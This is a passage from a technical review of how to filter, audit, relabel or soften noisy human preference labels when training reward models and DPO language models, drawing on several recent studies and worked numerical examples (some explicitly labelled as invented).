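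This supports Lin and colleagues' claim that a model learns more from a pair with a strong preference than from one with a weak preference. But the weak pairs may still be worth keeping, because a pair that is less useful than average can still improve the model. Pang and colleagues also tested SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that drops the pairs a model finds hardest. Its length-adjusted win rate was higher than ordinary DPO's in only two of five comparisons. In one of the others it was 3%, against 20% for ordinary DPO, although a gap that large may reflect poor training settings.

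Other results suggest that training on a small, well-chosen subset can work about as well as training on the full data. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 16,500 preference pairs from two models' solutions to mathematics problems, labelling the larger model's solution as preferred. A language model rated each solution on qualities such as whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gaps gave about 60% accuracy on hard problems, nearly the same as training on the full set.

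The main text doesn't report results for a random subset of 5,000, which might have done as well. The labels may also have mattered little. In another of the paper's experiments, the language model improved slightly even when the preferred solution had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* found that the results depended even less on the filtering threshold. Raising the minimum rating margin from one point to five reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at a margin of three. The experiment included no run on unfiltered pairs, so it does not show whether filtering helped.

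All three papers used AI ratings or comparisons between models of different strength, so their results may not carry over to crowd labels. Still, Lee and colleagues and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* both found that performance changed little over a wide range of subset sizes, which makes a precise threshold hard to justify.

### Choosing a threshold for 100,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs, 70,000 about helpfulness and 30,000 about harmlessness, and wants a reward model that agrees with experts. The developer scores each pair with a model that was not trained on it, then sorts each kind by preference difference (PD) and divides it into fifths. An expert then judges 200 random pairs from each fifth without seeing the labels.

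These 1,000 judgments are probably worth their cost. Pan and colleagues found that methods for handling noisy feedback brought limited gains without clean labels and generally did better with a few.

The disagreement rates in the table are invented. If the expert is right and the errors are random, then by the flip formula, N kept pairs with an error rate of ε are equivalent to N(1 − 2ε)² clean labels.

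| Last fifth included | Labels the expert rejects in that fifth | Pairs kept | Error rate among kept pairs | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest PD | 7% | 20,000 | 7% | 14,800 |
| Second | 14% | 40,000 | 10.5% | 25,000 |
| Third | 22% | 60,000 | 14.3% | 30,500 |
| Fourth | 32% | 80,000 | 18.8% | 31,300 |
| Lowest PD | 45% | 100,000 | 24% | 27,000 |

Keeping 80,000 pairs is best, but 60,000 is almost as good. The 20,000 pairs in the fourth fifth are worth including even though nearly a third of their labels are wrong. In general, extra pairs help if their value of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate, is more than about half the average for the pairs already kept. If the kept pairs have an average error rate of 14%, extra pairs help as long as fewer than about one in three of their labels are wrong.

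The expert's sample cannot show whether keeping 60% or 80% is better, because the 32% has a margin of error of six or seven points. Keeping 80% is safer because it covers more topics. It is also close to the 76% given by a rule of thumb in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, where the best share to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate. However, that rule comes from experiments that used artificially flipped labels and a different way of selecting examples.

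The developer then keeps 56,000 helpfulness pairs and 24,000 harmlessness pairs, using a separate preference difference (PD) cut-off for each kind. PD filtering keeps the pairs with the most negative gaps, so the expert should check those too.

The expected benefit of filtering is small. It raises the equivalent number of clean labels by about 16%, which adds less than 1% to the gain from optimisation on the curve that Aouad and colleagues found. If the filtered model is ten points better, removing random errors is unlikely to be the reason. The filter may have removed a systematic error, but the developer should first check whether the improvement comes from stretched scores or from a judge that shares the filter's preferences.

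The developer could train on the full data, on filtered sets of 80% and 60%, and on random sets of the same two sizes. Training three reward models on each set, 15 in total, would give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The developer should use one set of prompts to choose how much data to keep and another to report the result. A direct comparison on 1,000 prompts, with ties counted as half a win, has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the filtered model does not clearly beat the one trained on the full data, the developer should keep all 100,000 pairs.

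This calculation is not useful to a developer who wants to reproduce the crowd's split, because disagreements between the expert and the crowd are not errors for that purpose.

### Signs that a filter has gone too far

The clearest warning that a filter has chosen pairs poorly is that a reward model trained on them does worse than one trained on a random subset of the same size. Overall results can hide the harm if the model improves on easy pairs and gets worse on others, so the developer should measure accuracy separately by topic and by preference difference, on pairs held out before filtering. If accuracy falls toward 50% on the weaker preferences while experts still agree about them, the filter has removed examples that the reward model needed.

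Poor coverage can cause the same problem on new prompts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including HH-RLHF, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on both the size of the score gaps and how well the training comparisons connected to the test responses. A strict filter can increase the gaps while removing those connections.

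Overconfidence is another sign. If the new reward model exaggerates its preferences, the constant that best corrects its gaps on unfiltered pairs will rise above 1. RewardBench 2 provides a separate check with a category of questions that have several equally good answers. *ResponseRank* improved on this category when it learned from the agreement between annotators. If a reward model trained on filtered pairs does worse there than one trained on a random subset, it has probably seen too few close pairs to learn when a gap should be small.

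## What the filter removes and what those pairs were worth

A preference-difference (PD) filter removes a pair when the initial reward model gives its two responses nearly equal scores. The responses may really be equally good, or one may be better and the model may have failed to score it clearly higher. The score gap can't distinguish these cases. Removing equally good responses loses little useful training data, but a pair the model failed to separate may be exactly the kind of data that would improve the next reward model.

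### What the removed pairs contain

A developer can drop some pairs without regret, such as the one in HH-RLHF with two near-identical questions about running.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a very different pair. The prompt asks for the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012. The chosen response gives the right answer, and the rejected response gives a number about a tenth as large. Anyone could check the correct choice with a calculator. Yet for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this pair was harder than about 60% of the dataset, so a filter that kept the easier half would remove it.

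Gao, Li and colleagues measured difficulty by training a language model with DPO on a random half of the data and computing its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with new splits and averaged three losses for each pair. The loss rises as the signed score gap falls, so ranking pairs by loss is close to ranking them by signed gap, using models that were not trained on that pair's label.

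Pairs can have small or negative gaps for several reasons.

| Pair | Why the gap is small or negative | What is lost with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Little separates the responses in quality | Evidence that their scores should be close |
| Wrong label | Similar pairs contradict it | Nothing, if the target is the clean loss |
| Hard pair | The model lacks the knowledge to judge it | A correct example of something the model can't yet do |
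| Contested pair | Labels on similar pairs point both ways | Evidence of how the crowd splits |
| Poor prompt | Neither response can be good | Very little |

A PD filter removes only some pairs of each kind, since wrong labels and contested pairs can also have large absolute gaps.

If pairs were difficult mainly because their two responses were close in quality, an outside judge should rate the responses in those pairs more alike. Gao, Li and colleagues checked this by dividing pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups and comparing them on response length, score gaps from a published reward model, and differences between GPT-4's ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward-model gaps, but the distributions overlapped too much for any of these measures to identify a difficult pair.

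The printed examples suggest that wrong labels become more common toward the difficult end. The three pairs near the 60% mark, which include the long sum and a translation from Japanese to Filipino, all have correct labels. Among the three hardest pairs, at least two labels look wrong. One of these prompts asks only for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen response also adds a long description of the coast. Nine hand-picked examples can't show how common each kind is, but they show that one cut-off can remove both correct and incorrect labels.

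*Clean First, Align Later* compared 50 flagged HelpSteer2 pairs with 50 that the committee of reward models had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, which usually led to generic or invented responses, but some flagged pairs had correct labels. The kept pairs tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question.

The same benchmark provides indirect evidence on a larger scale, because it also tested reversing the flagged labels. If most of them were wrong, reversing them should help about as much as removing them. This happened on HH-RLHF, where average reward rose from 6.00 to 7.01 with reversal and to 7.29 with removal. On HelpSteer2, reversal lowered the reward from 6.51 to 5.46, while removal raised it to 6.83. This fits what *Clean First, Align Later* found by reading the pairs, since reversing a label can't repair a bad prompt.

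The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to interpret. Reversal halved the reward, which could mean that many flagged pairs had two harmful responses. But removing only the pairs that all six models voted against also halved it, while removing the larger set that a majority voted against raised it by a third. Something other than label quality may have affected those runs.

### What a label on a close pair can teach

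Suppose a developer wants to measure the true score gap of one pair by collecting labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each label carries an amount of information about the gap equal to:

p(1 − p)

This quantity is called Fisher information. The variance of the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the total information, so more information per label means fewer labels are needed. The table compares this task with the easier one of finding which response the majority prefers.

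| Preference probability p | True score gap | Information per label | Labels to measure the gap to within 0.4 | Labels for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 97 | about 270 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 100 | about 65 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 128 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 267 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 2,425 | 1 |

A label on a clear pair is the best evidence of which response annotators prefer, but labels on close pairs give the most information about the size of the reward gap. If 99% of annotators prefer one response, a single label almost certainly identifies it. But telling a gap of 4.6 from a gap of 4.2 takes thousands of labels, because so few annotators choose the other response.

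A reward model does not estimate each gap separately, however. It learns which features make a response better, and for that purpose the responses also have to differ. In the simplest case, a response's score is a weight *w* times one feature, such as how much detail it gives. If the responses differ by *x* on that feature, the gap is *wx*, and the label's information about *w* is:

p(1 − p)x²

The two questions about running differ very little, so *x* might be 0.1. With p at 0.5, the information is 0.0025. A pair with *x* at 2 and p at 0.9 gives 0.36, or 144 times as much. With several features, the most informative close pairs have responses that differ a lot in ways that roughly cancel out, such as one that is accurate but curt and another that is friendly but slightly wrong. An even split on that pair shows how the crowd trades accuracy against friendliness, which a pair with an obvious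 winner can't show.

All of this assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If most of the crowd misses a factual error in one of the responses, the labels for that pair still show which response the crowd prefers, but they are misleading about accuracy.

#### Why clear preferences make ranking easier

Luo and colleagues analyse a different task, choosing the best response to each prompt. They measure failure by regret, which is how much true score is lost, on average, by taking the reward model's favourite response instead of the best one. Their margin condition limits how often the crowd is close to evenly split between the best response and an alternative. The share of prompts where p is within t of 0.5 must be at most:

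c × t^(α/(1 − α))

Here c is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1, with a larger α meaning fewer close choices. Under this condition, regret is at most a constant times the mean squared error of the scores raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). If more data cuts the squared error to a hundredth of its former value, the bound on regret falls to about a fifth of its former value without the condition, a tenth at α = 0.5, and nearly a hundredth as α approaches 1. When few choices are close, small errors in the scores rarely change which response comes first.

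This is compatible with the result on information. Close pairs help a reward model measure small gaps accurately, but under the margin condition those gaps seldom matter.

The theorem is not an argument for filtering, because its margin condition concerns the prompts and responses on which the reward model will be used. Filtering makes the training data appear to meet that condition but doesn't change the responses the reward model will later compare. In reinforcement learning, those responses come from the same language model, and many will be close in quality.

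Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they redrew the preference probability of each pair in a subset of the dataset at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The subset ranged from 10% to 80% of the pairs. Regret rose and became more variable as the share of redrawn pairs grew, which they take as support for careful curation and possibly for filtering out ambiguous samples.

But the redrawn probabilities were unrelated to the true scores. A redrawn label is as likely to favour the worse response as the better one, so redrawing 80% of the pairs amounts to replacing 80% of the labels with coin flips. In a naturally close pair, an even split correctly reflects the small gap between the two responses. The simulation also compared corrupted labels with clean ones and did not test removing the corrupted pairs.

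### Training on one tenth of the data at a time

Wang and colleagues tested how useful pairs at each level of preference strength are for training. They sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by the average signed gap across their ten models, divided them into ten groups of about 15,000, and trained a new reward model from scratch on each group alone.

Reward models trained on either of the two lowest groups, where the average gap was negative, did worse than chance on held-out labels. The next two groups had gaps around zero, and models trained on them were right about 50% of the time. Each of the other six groups produced a useful reward model, but the group with the strongest preferences did not produce the best one.

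The two lowest groups contained information pointing the wrong way. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels and trained again, accuracy on the held-out labels improved markedly. They also trained on growing subsets, starting with the pairs with the lowest gaps, and needed a substantial amount of good data to overcome the damage from those pairs.

The below-chance result arises partly because sorting by signed gap puts legitimate minority votes in the lowest groups along with mistakes. If 80% of a crowd prefers the more detailed response on every pair, a model trained only on the other 20% of the labels would learn to prefer less detail. So poor results from the lowest groups don't show how many of the labels are errors. For a developer who wants the clean loss, GPT-4's rejection of most labels with strongly negative gaps is better evidence that many of them are wrong.

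The groups near zero come closest to what a PD filter removes, and reward models learned almost nothing from them. This is good evidence that many close pairs in HH-RLHF are like the two questions about running, with responses too similar to be informative. It does not show that the pairs are worthless in the full dataset. A reward model that learned from them to give similar responses similar scores would not gain accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The groups may also contain correct labels on hard pairs and roughly as many wrong ones, and the two would cancel out.

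On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell toward zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to surface patterns. In their pair about a singer's home address, for example, the chosen response begins with "No" and the rejected one with "Yes", so a reward model could learn to favor responses that begin with "No" without learning anything about privacy. A strict filter would therefore leave a dataset in which such shortcuts work unusually well.

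### Dropping the pairs that a model finds hardest

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that even a correctly labelled pair can harm a language model if judging it exceeds the model's capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest pairs, usually half, and trains on them in order of increasing difficulty.

They tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller mixture of about 7,000 pairs. All four did better when trained on the easier pairs than on the whole dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, keeping half of UltraFeedback raised Llama-3's length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 24.9% and Mistral's from 15.1% to 27.1%. The gains may depend on the training setup, since Pang and colleagues later found that the method beat ordinary DPO in only two of five comparisons.

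Some of the evidence does point to model capacity. The order in which models learned the pairs was very consistent across 40 runs with different models and training samples, so difficulty is not just an accident of one run. The best share of the smaller dataset to keep also grew with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. A developer who scores pairs with a small reward model may therefore remove examples that a larger one could have learned from.

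The case against wrong labels as an explanation is weaker. Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, found that performance still declined once training reached them, and concluded that label noise is not the main cause. But reversing a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal would leave 70% wrong. Their examples suggest such a mixture, with correct labels near the 60% mark, where the group begins, and incorrect ones among the hardest pairs.

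Removing difficult pairs also had a cost in mathematics. They tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Language model | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO, easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |

All four scores fell, though the drops for Gemma and Qwen are small enough to be due to chance. Part of Mistral's drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Gao, Li and colleagues also blame the loss of mathematical examples, which are often among the difficult pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6%. This strongly suggests that the pairs just beyond the cut-off were useful, even though the stricter cut produced a better chatbot.

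These experiments train language models directly. Gao, Li and colleagues caution that they validated the principle only for DPO, so its effect on a separate reward model could differ.

### Selecting the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the reverse, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They calculate the gaps with a published Llama-3 model trained with DPO. The model's score for a response reflects how much more likely DPO has made it to write that response.

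Qi and colleagues argue that a pair's effect on the model during training, σ(−Δ), shrinks as the gap grows, so the model learns little from a pair with a large gap. Although σ(−Δ) keeps rising as the gap becomes negative, they leave that case out of their argument because a negative gap suggests an inverted preference. Yet their method sorts by signed gap, so it picks the most negative gaps first. If more than 10% of a dataset's gaps are negative, the selected set contains no close pairs with positive gaps.

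They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The benchmark's Chat-Hard category contains pairs in which the responses differ subtly or the worse one looks appealing, so it is one of the few direct tests of how selection affects hard pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
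| **Chat-Hard** | | | | |
| All pairs | 60.4 | 68.9 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| Random 10% | 51.6 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 69.4 |
| Smallest gaps, 10% | 63.4 | 77.9 | 64.3 | 71.0 |
| Large margins, 10% | 55.9 | 69.3 | 62.2 | 70.9 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| All pairs | 56.2 | 83.5 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| Random 10% | 55.9 | 63.4 | 68.9 | 75.6 |
| Smallest gaps, 10% | 55.3 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Large margins, 10% | 55.1 | 63.3 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

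Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps beat selecting a random subset on Chat-Hard for every dataset, by 12 to 14 points on two of them. On Skywork, it also beat using the full data by nine points. Chat-Hard has fewer than 500 pairs, so differences of three or four points could be chance, but the differences of nine points or more are larger than that.

Qi and colleagues also varied the share of SHP pairs they kept. Chat-Hard accuracy peaked at 64.5% when they kept the 15% of pairs with the lowest gaps, and fell to 60.4% as they added the rest. Perhaps people often preferred the less superficially attractive response in pairs with negative gaps, and Chat-Hard tests for that kind of preference.

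On reasoning, however, the selected pairs did worse than the full data on all four datasets. On Skywork, the 22-point loss came mostly from having less data, since a random 10% lost 20 points. On RLHFlow, the random subset lost less than two points and the selected one more than seven, so most of the loss came from the choice of pairs.

The rows for large margins come from a comparison method that Qi and colleagues credit to the Selective DPO paper. They describe it as favouring large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't quite match the original, so it is unclear exactly what they ran. As reported, it did better than the random subset on Chat-Hard for all four datasets. This is some evidence that preferring large gaps doesn't always ruin a reward model on hard pairs. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, far less than the half that Selective DPO normally keeps.

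#### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with the lowest gaps taught a reward model the wrong preferences, while Qi and colleagues found such pairs the most useful. The source of the gaps could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on the same dataset, so a negative gap meant that a pair's label conflicted with the other labels. The Llama-3 model had learned its preferences from other data. A label that conflicted with those preferences could still be consistent with the rest of the dataset, so the new reward model could learn something from the pair that the Llama-3 model had not.

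Label quality probably matters too, because a set of low-gap pairs contains more useful examples when fewer labels are wrong. Three of the four datasets that Qi and colleagues used are synthetic. Applying their method to raw HH-RLHF with a model trained on HH-RLHF would be risky, since about a quarter of the average gaps in that dataset are negative.

Studies that favour large gaps also often measure them differently. Pang and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference between an AI judge's ratings, which estimates how clearly one response is better. A gap from DPO shows how far a language model has already learned a preference, so a pair with a large gap by one measure can have a small gap by the other.

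A measure called alignment potential combines the two. It is the gap that a separate, trusted reward model gives a pair, minus the gap that the language model in training already gives it.

| Pair | Trusted reward model's gap | Language model's current gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pair, not yet learned | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Clear pair, already learned | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

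The language model's gap alone can't separate the hard arithmetic pair from the tie, and the trusted model's gap alone can't separate it from the pair already learned. The combined measure puts the hard pair first, but it works only as well as the trusted model does. If that model can't add large numbers either, it will give the hard pair a small gap, and the pair will look like a tie.

### Having doubtful pairs checked

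Skywork AI, a company that publishes open reward models, uses its reward model's mistakes to decide which data to collect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a pool of public preference pairs and a smaller set that human annotators had verified. The annotators could use search engines and language models, had to look up factual claims, and had code run before judging it.

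The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on the human-verified pairs and searched the unverified pool for similar ones. If the model preferred the wrong response in a verified pair, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. If it preferred the right response with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which gives one pair at p = 0.9 and four at p = 0.6. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and the reward model trained on the results.

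The first stage produced about a million pairs. A second stage scaled up to tens of millions without further human labels. It kept a pair without relabelling when the reward model was confident in the existing label, so only doubtful pairs were checked further. The final training set contained 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

Of the resulting reward models, the one with 3 billion parameters averaged 77.1 over seven benchmarks, while the company's earlier model with 8 billion averaged 69.1. The new models also had far more data, and it was better checked, so the gain can't be credited to the treatment of doubtful pairs alone. Liu and colleagues report that their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, confirm the value of both the human labels and the guided AI labels. For crowd-labelled data, the result at least shows that a developer can build an excellent reward model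 while seeking out the kinds of pairs that a score-gap filter tends to discard.

### What happens to minority views

The filtering experiments described here do not break down their results by annotator group. Many of them used AI-labelled datasets, which have no minority of human annotators whose labels a filter could remove. The likely effects on such groups can still be inferred from the filtering rules.

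Suppose a crowd splits 55 to 45 on a topic because of differing values, the responses in each pair represent the two sides, and the reward model has learned the split correctly. Every pair on the topic then has a PD of 0.2, whichever side the annotator took, and a PD filter would probably remove both sides' labels. The next reward model would have to score responses on the topic using what it learned from other data, and its scores might not match either group's view.

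If the split is 80 to 20, every pair has a PD of 1.39, and the filter will probably keep most of them, including those with the minority's labels. A filter that sorts by signed gap would remove those pairs first, because their gap is −1.39.

Neither filter changes which view a single reward model ranks first when the split is 80 to 20, but the signed filter gives the language model a stronger incentive to always give the majority's answer.

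### Auditing the removed pairs

A developer can find out what a filter has removed by having experts read a sample. In the earlier example, the developer removed the 20,000 pairs with the lowest PD from a set of 100,000. The developer could draw 300 of the removed pairs at random and mix in 100 kept pairs as a baseline, without telling the experts which are which.

Two experts judge each pair independently, without seeing the original label or the score gap. Besides the "both are good" and "both are bad" options that Yeh and colleagues used, they need the options "the prompt is unusable" and "it depends on what the user values". They should also be able to look up facts and run code, because otherwise they may miss the same errors the crowd missed. When the two disagree, they should explain their reasons before a third expert decides whether one made a mistake or the pair is contested.

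The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Experts' finding | Pairs in the sample | Estimate for all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One response is better, and the label is right | 93 | 6,200 |
| One response is better, and the label is wrong | 66 | 4,400 |
| Equally good or equally bad | 90 | 6,000 |
| Contested | 27 | 1,800 |
| Unusable prompt | 24 | 1,600 |

The estimate of 6,200 correct labels has a margin of error of about 1,000. If the experts had to choose a response in every tied pair, they would reject about 45% of the labels in the first three rows, which matches the error rate in the earlier example. At that rate the removed pairs look almost worthless, because by the flip formula 20,000 labels with 45% errors are equivalent to only 200 clean ones.

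That calculation assumes the same error rate for all the removed pairs, but the audit may show that the rate varies. Suppose 2,000 of them are about mathematics and the experts reject only 10% of those labels. These 2,000 pairs are equivalent to 1,280 clean labels, over six times the estimate for the whole removed set. The developer should put them back and leave the rest out.

A sample of 300 would contain only about 30 mathematics pairs, too few to establish a 10% error rate. If a topic looks promising, the developer should have experts judge another 100 pairs from it, which would reduce the margin of error to about six percentage points.

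#### Testing on hard pairs

The audit shows which pairs the filter removed. To find out whether losing them matters, the developer needs to train reward models on the filtered data, the full data and a random subset, then compare them on hard pairs that were set aside before filtering and have expert-verified labels.

Wang and colleagues divided their held-out pairs into 20 groups by preference strength and found that training methods differed mainly on the ambiguous and probably mislabelled pairs, where the crowd's labels are least reliable. Ordinary training scored higher than their noise-reducing methods on the crowd's original labels, but its accuracy fluctuated widely on labels from GPT-4. A developer who used only the original labels might have chosen a model that had learned the crowd's mistakes.

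The choice of test pairs can also bias the result. If the developer picks pairs that the initial reward model got wrong, almost any new reward model will look better on them, because some of the initial errors were due to chance. Choosing hard pairs by topic or by the experts' judgment is safer. With 500 pairs, if two reward models rank 15% of them differently, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

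If the dataset records who supplied each label, the developer should also compare removal rates across groups of annotators. When a filter removes 20% of all pairs but 35% of those from one group, that group may have had harder prompts, made more mistakes or held different values. Before training on the remaining pairs, the developer should look at the experts' findings for that group's pairs, which should help show which explanation is right.

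## Alternatives to discarding pairs

Removing a doubtful pair discards two responses along with the label. Often the responses are fine, and the problem is that the label is wrong or that the loss treats a weak preference as a certain one. Developers can keep such pairs and still limit the damage, but they need more information to do so. Some methods require new human judgments, others require an estimate of each preference's strength, and the most elaborate require the rate at which labels are wrong.

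### Relabelling doubtful pairs

Relabelling requires few assumptions, but its value depends on which pairs people relabel. If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong, relabelling a random 6% of the pairs corrects only 1.5% of all the labels.

*RLTHF* sends people the pairs whose labels are most likely to be wrong. It was designed for unlabelled data, so a language model first labels every pair. A developer who already has crowd labels could start from those. The remaining steps are:

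1. Train a reward model on the labels and sort the pairs by signed score gap.
2. Flip the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone.
3. Ask people to judge the pairs that come next in the order, where the right answer is harder to predict.
4. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs with large positive gaps. Leave out the pairs in between for now, then sort everything again and repeat.

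On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. About 9,700 human labels, or 6% of the dataset, produced a reward model with 89.6% accuracy. The same number of labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about one point.

The targeting worked only in combination with repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful pairs. In a version that started from a weaker language model's labels, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, so the method still relies on temporary removal.

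The 6% figure is probably optimistic, because *RLTHF* collected no new human judgments. It used the existing HH-RLHF labels as the human answers, after flipping the 25% that a reward model contradicted. Every "human" answer therefore matched that reward model's ranking, which another reward model can learn more easily than the choices of a real crowd. People are also most likely to disagree on the pairs that the method sends them, so a developer should budget for several judgments on each pair, or for experts.

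### Flipping suspected errors

Flipping labels requires no new ones, but the developer must be confident about which labels are wrong. If 70% of the labels in a flagged group are wrong, flipping them all leaves 30% wrong. If 14% of the labels in the rest of the dataset are wrong, the earlier rule for adding pairs implies that a group is worth keeping when fewer than about a third of its labels are wrong. Flipping is therefore better than removing the group only if more than about two-thirds of its labels were wrong originally. If between one-third and two-thirds were wrong, removing the group is best.

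Some groups in HH-RLHF are above the upper threshold, since GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels that had strongly negative average gaps. Wang and colleagues found that flipping suspected errors improved accuracy and made reinforcement learning steadier. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model, the language model drifted away quickly and erratically late in training when they used an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained on flipped labels, it moved away at a steady rate. GPT-4 judged the resulting responses to harmful prompts clearly better, but the gain in helpfulness was smaller.

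*RLTHF* also reports that flipping the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model contradicted raised a DPO model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%, on about 4,000 prompts. On summaries the gain was only 0.8 points, which could be chance.

*Clean First, Align Later* compared flipping labels with removing pairs, using five ways of flagging pairs on four datasets. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping beat the uncleaned data in only three, once by just 0.005. In one exception, which fits the thresholds above, flipping the HH-RLHF labels that all six reward models in the committee rejected gave a reward of 6.84, while removing those pairs gave 6.28. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence of an error than a majority, and HH-RLHF has many errors.

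Flipping a label corrects a pair only if one response is better and the annotator chose the other. In the pair where the user asked about robbing a neighbour's house, flipping would teach the reward model to prefer different advice on burglary. If the two responses are tied, flipping replaces one arbitrary label with another. If annotators disagree about a pair, flipping replaces a real minority vote with the majority's view, which makes the reward model overconfident. Wrongly flipping a label also does more harm than wrongly removing a pair, because it adds an error instead of just losing a correct label.

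### Soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label tells the reward model how strong a preference should be, not only which response won. If t is the target for response A and Δ is A's lead, the loss is:

−t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ)

In the earlier example, 70% of the crowd prefers A and the reward model scores A one point higher. With a target of 0.7, the training loss equals the expected loss of 0.61, and the developer discards no data. Training also stops pushing the two scores apart once A leads by 0.85.

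A soft target helps even when it is imperfect. The loss differs from the expected loss by the error in the target multiplied by the gap between the two predicted rewards. For a pair with a true preference probability of 0.7, a target of 0.8 is off by 0.1, while a single label is off by 0.3 or 0.7.

Repeated labels are the best source for the target probability. For example, a 3–1 split gives a target of 0.75. If each pair has only one label, the developer can use the probability from a reward model that was not trained on that pair. This removes much of the randomness but copies that model's biases, such as favoring longer responses.

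Label smoothing uses the same target probability, 1 − α, for every label, so it needs no separate estimate for each pair. At α = 0.1, the target is 0.9 and the loss on a single label is lowest at a reward gap of 2.20. A network that memorises the label therefore settles at that gap instead of driving it toward infinity.

Label smoothing does not undo label noise. Its loss equals the average loss after randomly flipping a share α of the labels, so it shrinks the reward gaps further. On the 70–30 pair, smoothing at α = 0.1 lowers the average target from 0.70 to 0.66 and the ideal gap from 0.85 to 0.66. When a label is wrong, smoothing still gives the worse response a target of 0.9.

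Wang and colleagues found label smoothing useful on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the strongest preferences, where memorisation was worst. It kept the training loss from falling to zero and clearly improved performance on held-out pairs. For the full dataset, they smoothed only the labels with negative average gaps.

### Margins that grow with preference strength

A margin asks the reward model to separate the responses by more when the preference is strong. If m is the margin, the loss is:

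−log σ(Δ − m)

At a gap of 1, the gradient that widens the gap has magnitude 0.27 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 2. Wang and colleagues set each margin to the average gap from their ten reward models. Their printed equation puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so their experiments presumably subtracted it from the gap inside the logarithm.

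If the average gap is negative, the margin is also negative and reduces the label's effect on training. The mislabelled pair about studying for a test had an average gap of −5.86. In a new reward model that scores both responses equally, the margin would reduce the size of this label's gradient with respect to the score difference from 0.5 to 0.003.

Adding margins to all the data improved the reward model's accuracy, but the model still overfitted the original labels, and reinforcement learning became as unstable as with ordinary training. Both problems eased when Wang and colleagues combined margins with flipping or smoothing labels.

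Positive margins also distort probabilities. With a margin of 1 on every label, the best gap for a 70–30 pair rises from 0.85 to 1.43, so the reward model predicts that 81% of annotators prefer A. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should use soft labels instead.

### Ordinal labels with ties

Developers who are still collecting data can let annotators report ties and degrees of preference. A standard model for three answers adds a threshold, c, to the Bradley-Terry model:

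- A is better: σ(Δ − c)
- B is better: σ(−Δ − c)
- Tie: the remaining probability

When c is 1 and the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 27% chance that each response is preferred and a 46% chance of a tie. If A's score is higher by 1, the chances are 50% for A, 38% for a tie and 12% for B. Training fits c along with the scores, and a rating scale with more options needs more thresholds.

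A tie label is then useful evidence. The loss on a tie is 0.77 when the two responses have equal scores and 2.29 when one scores 3 higher, so training pulls the scores together. Many developers discard ties and lose this information.

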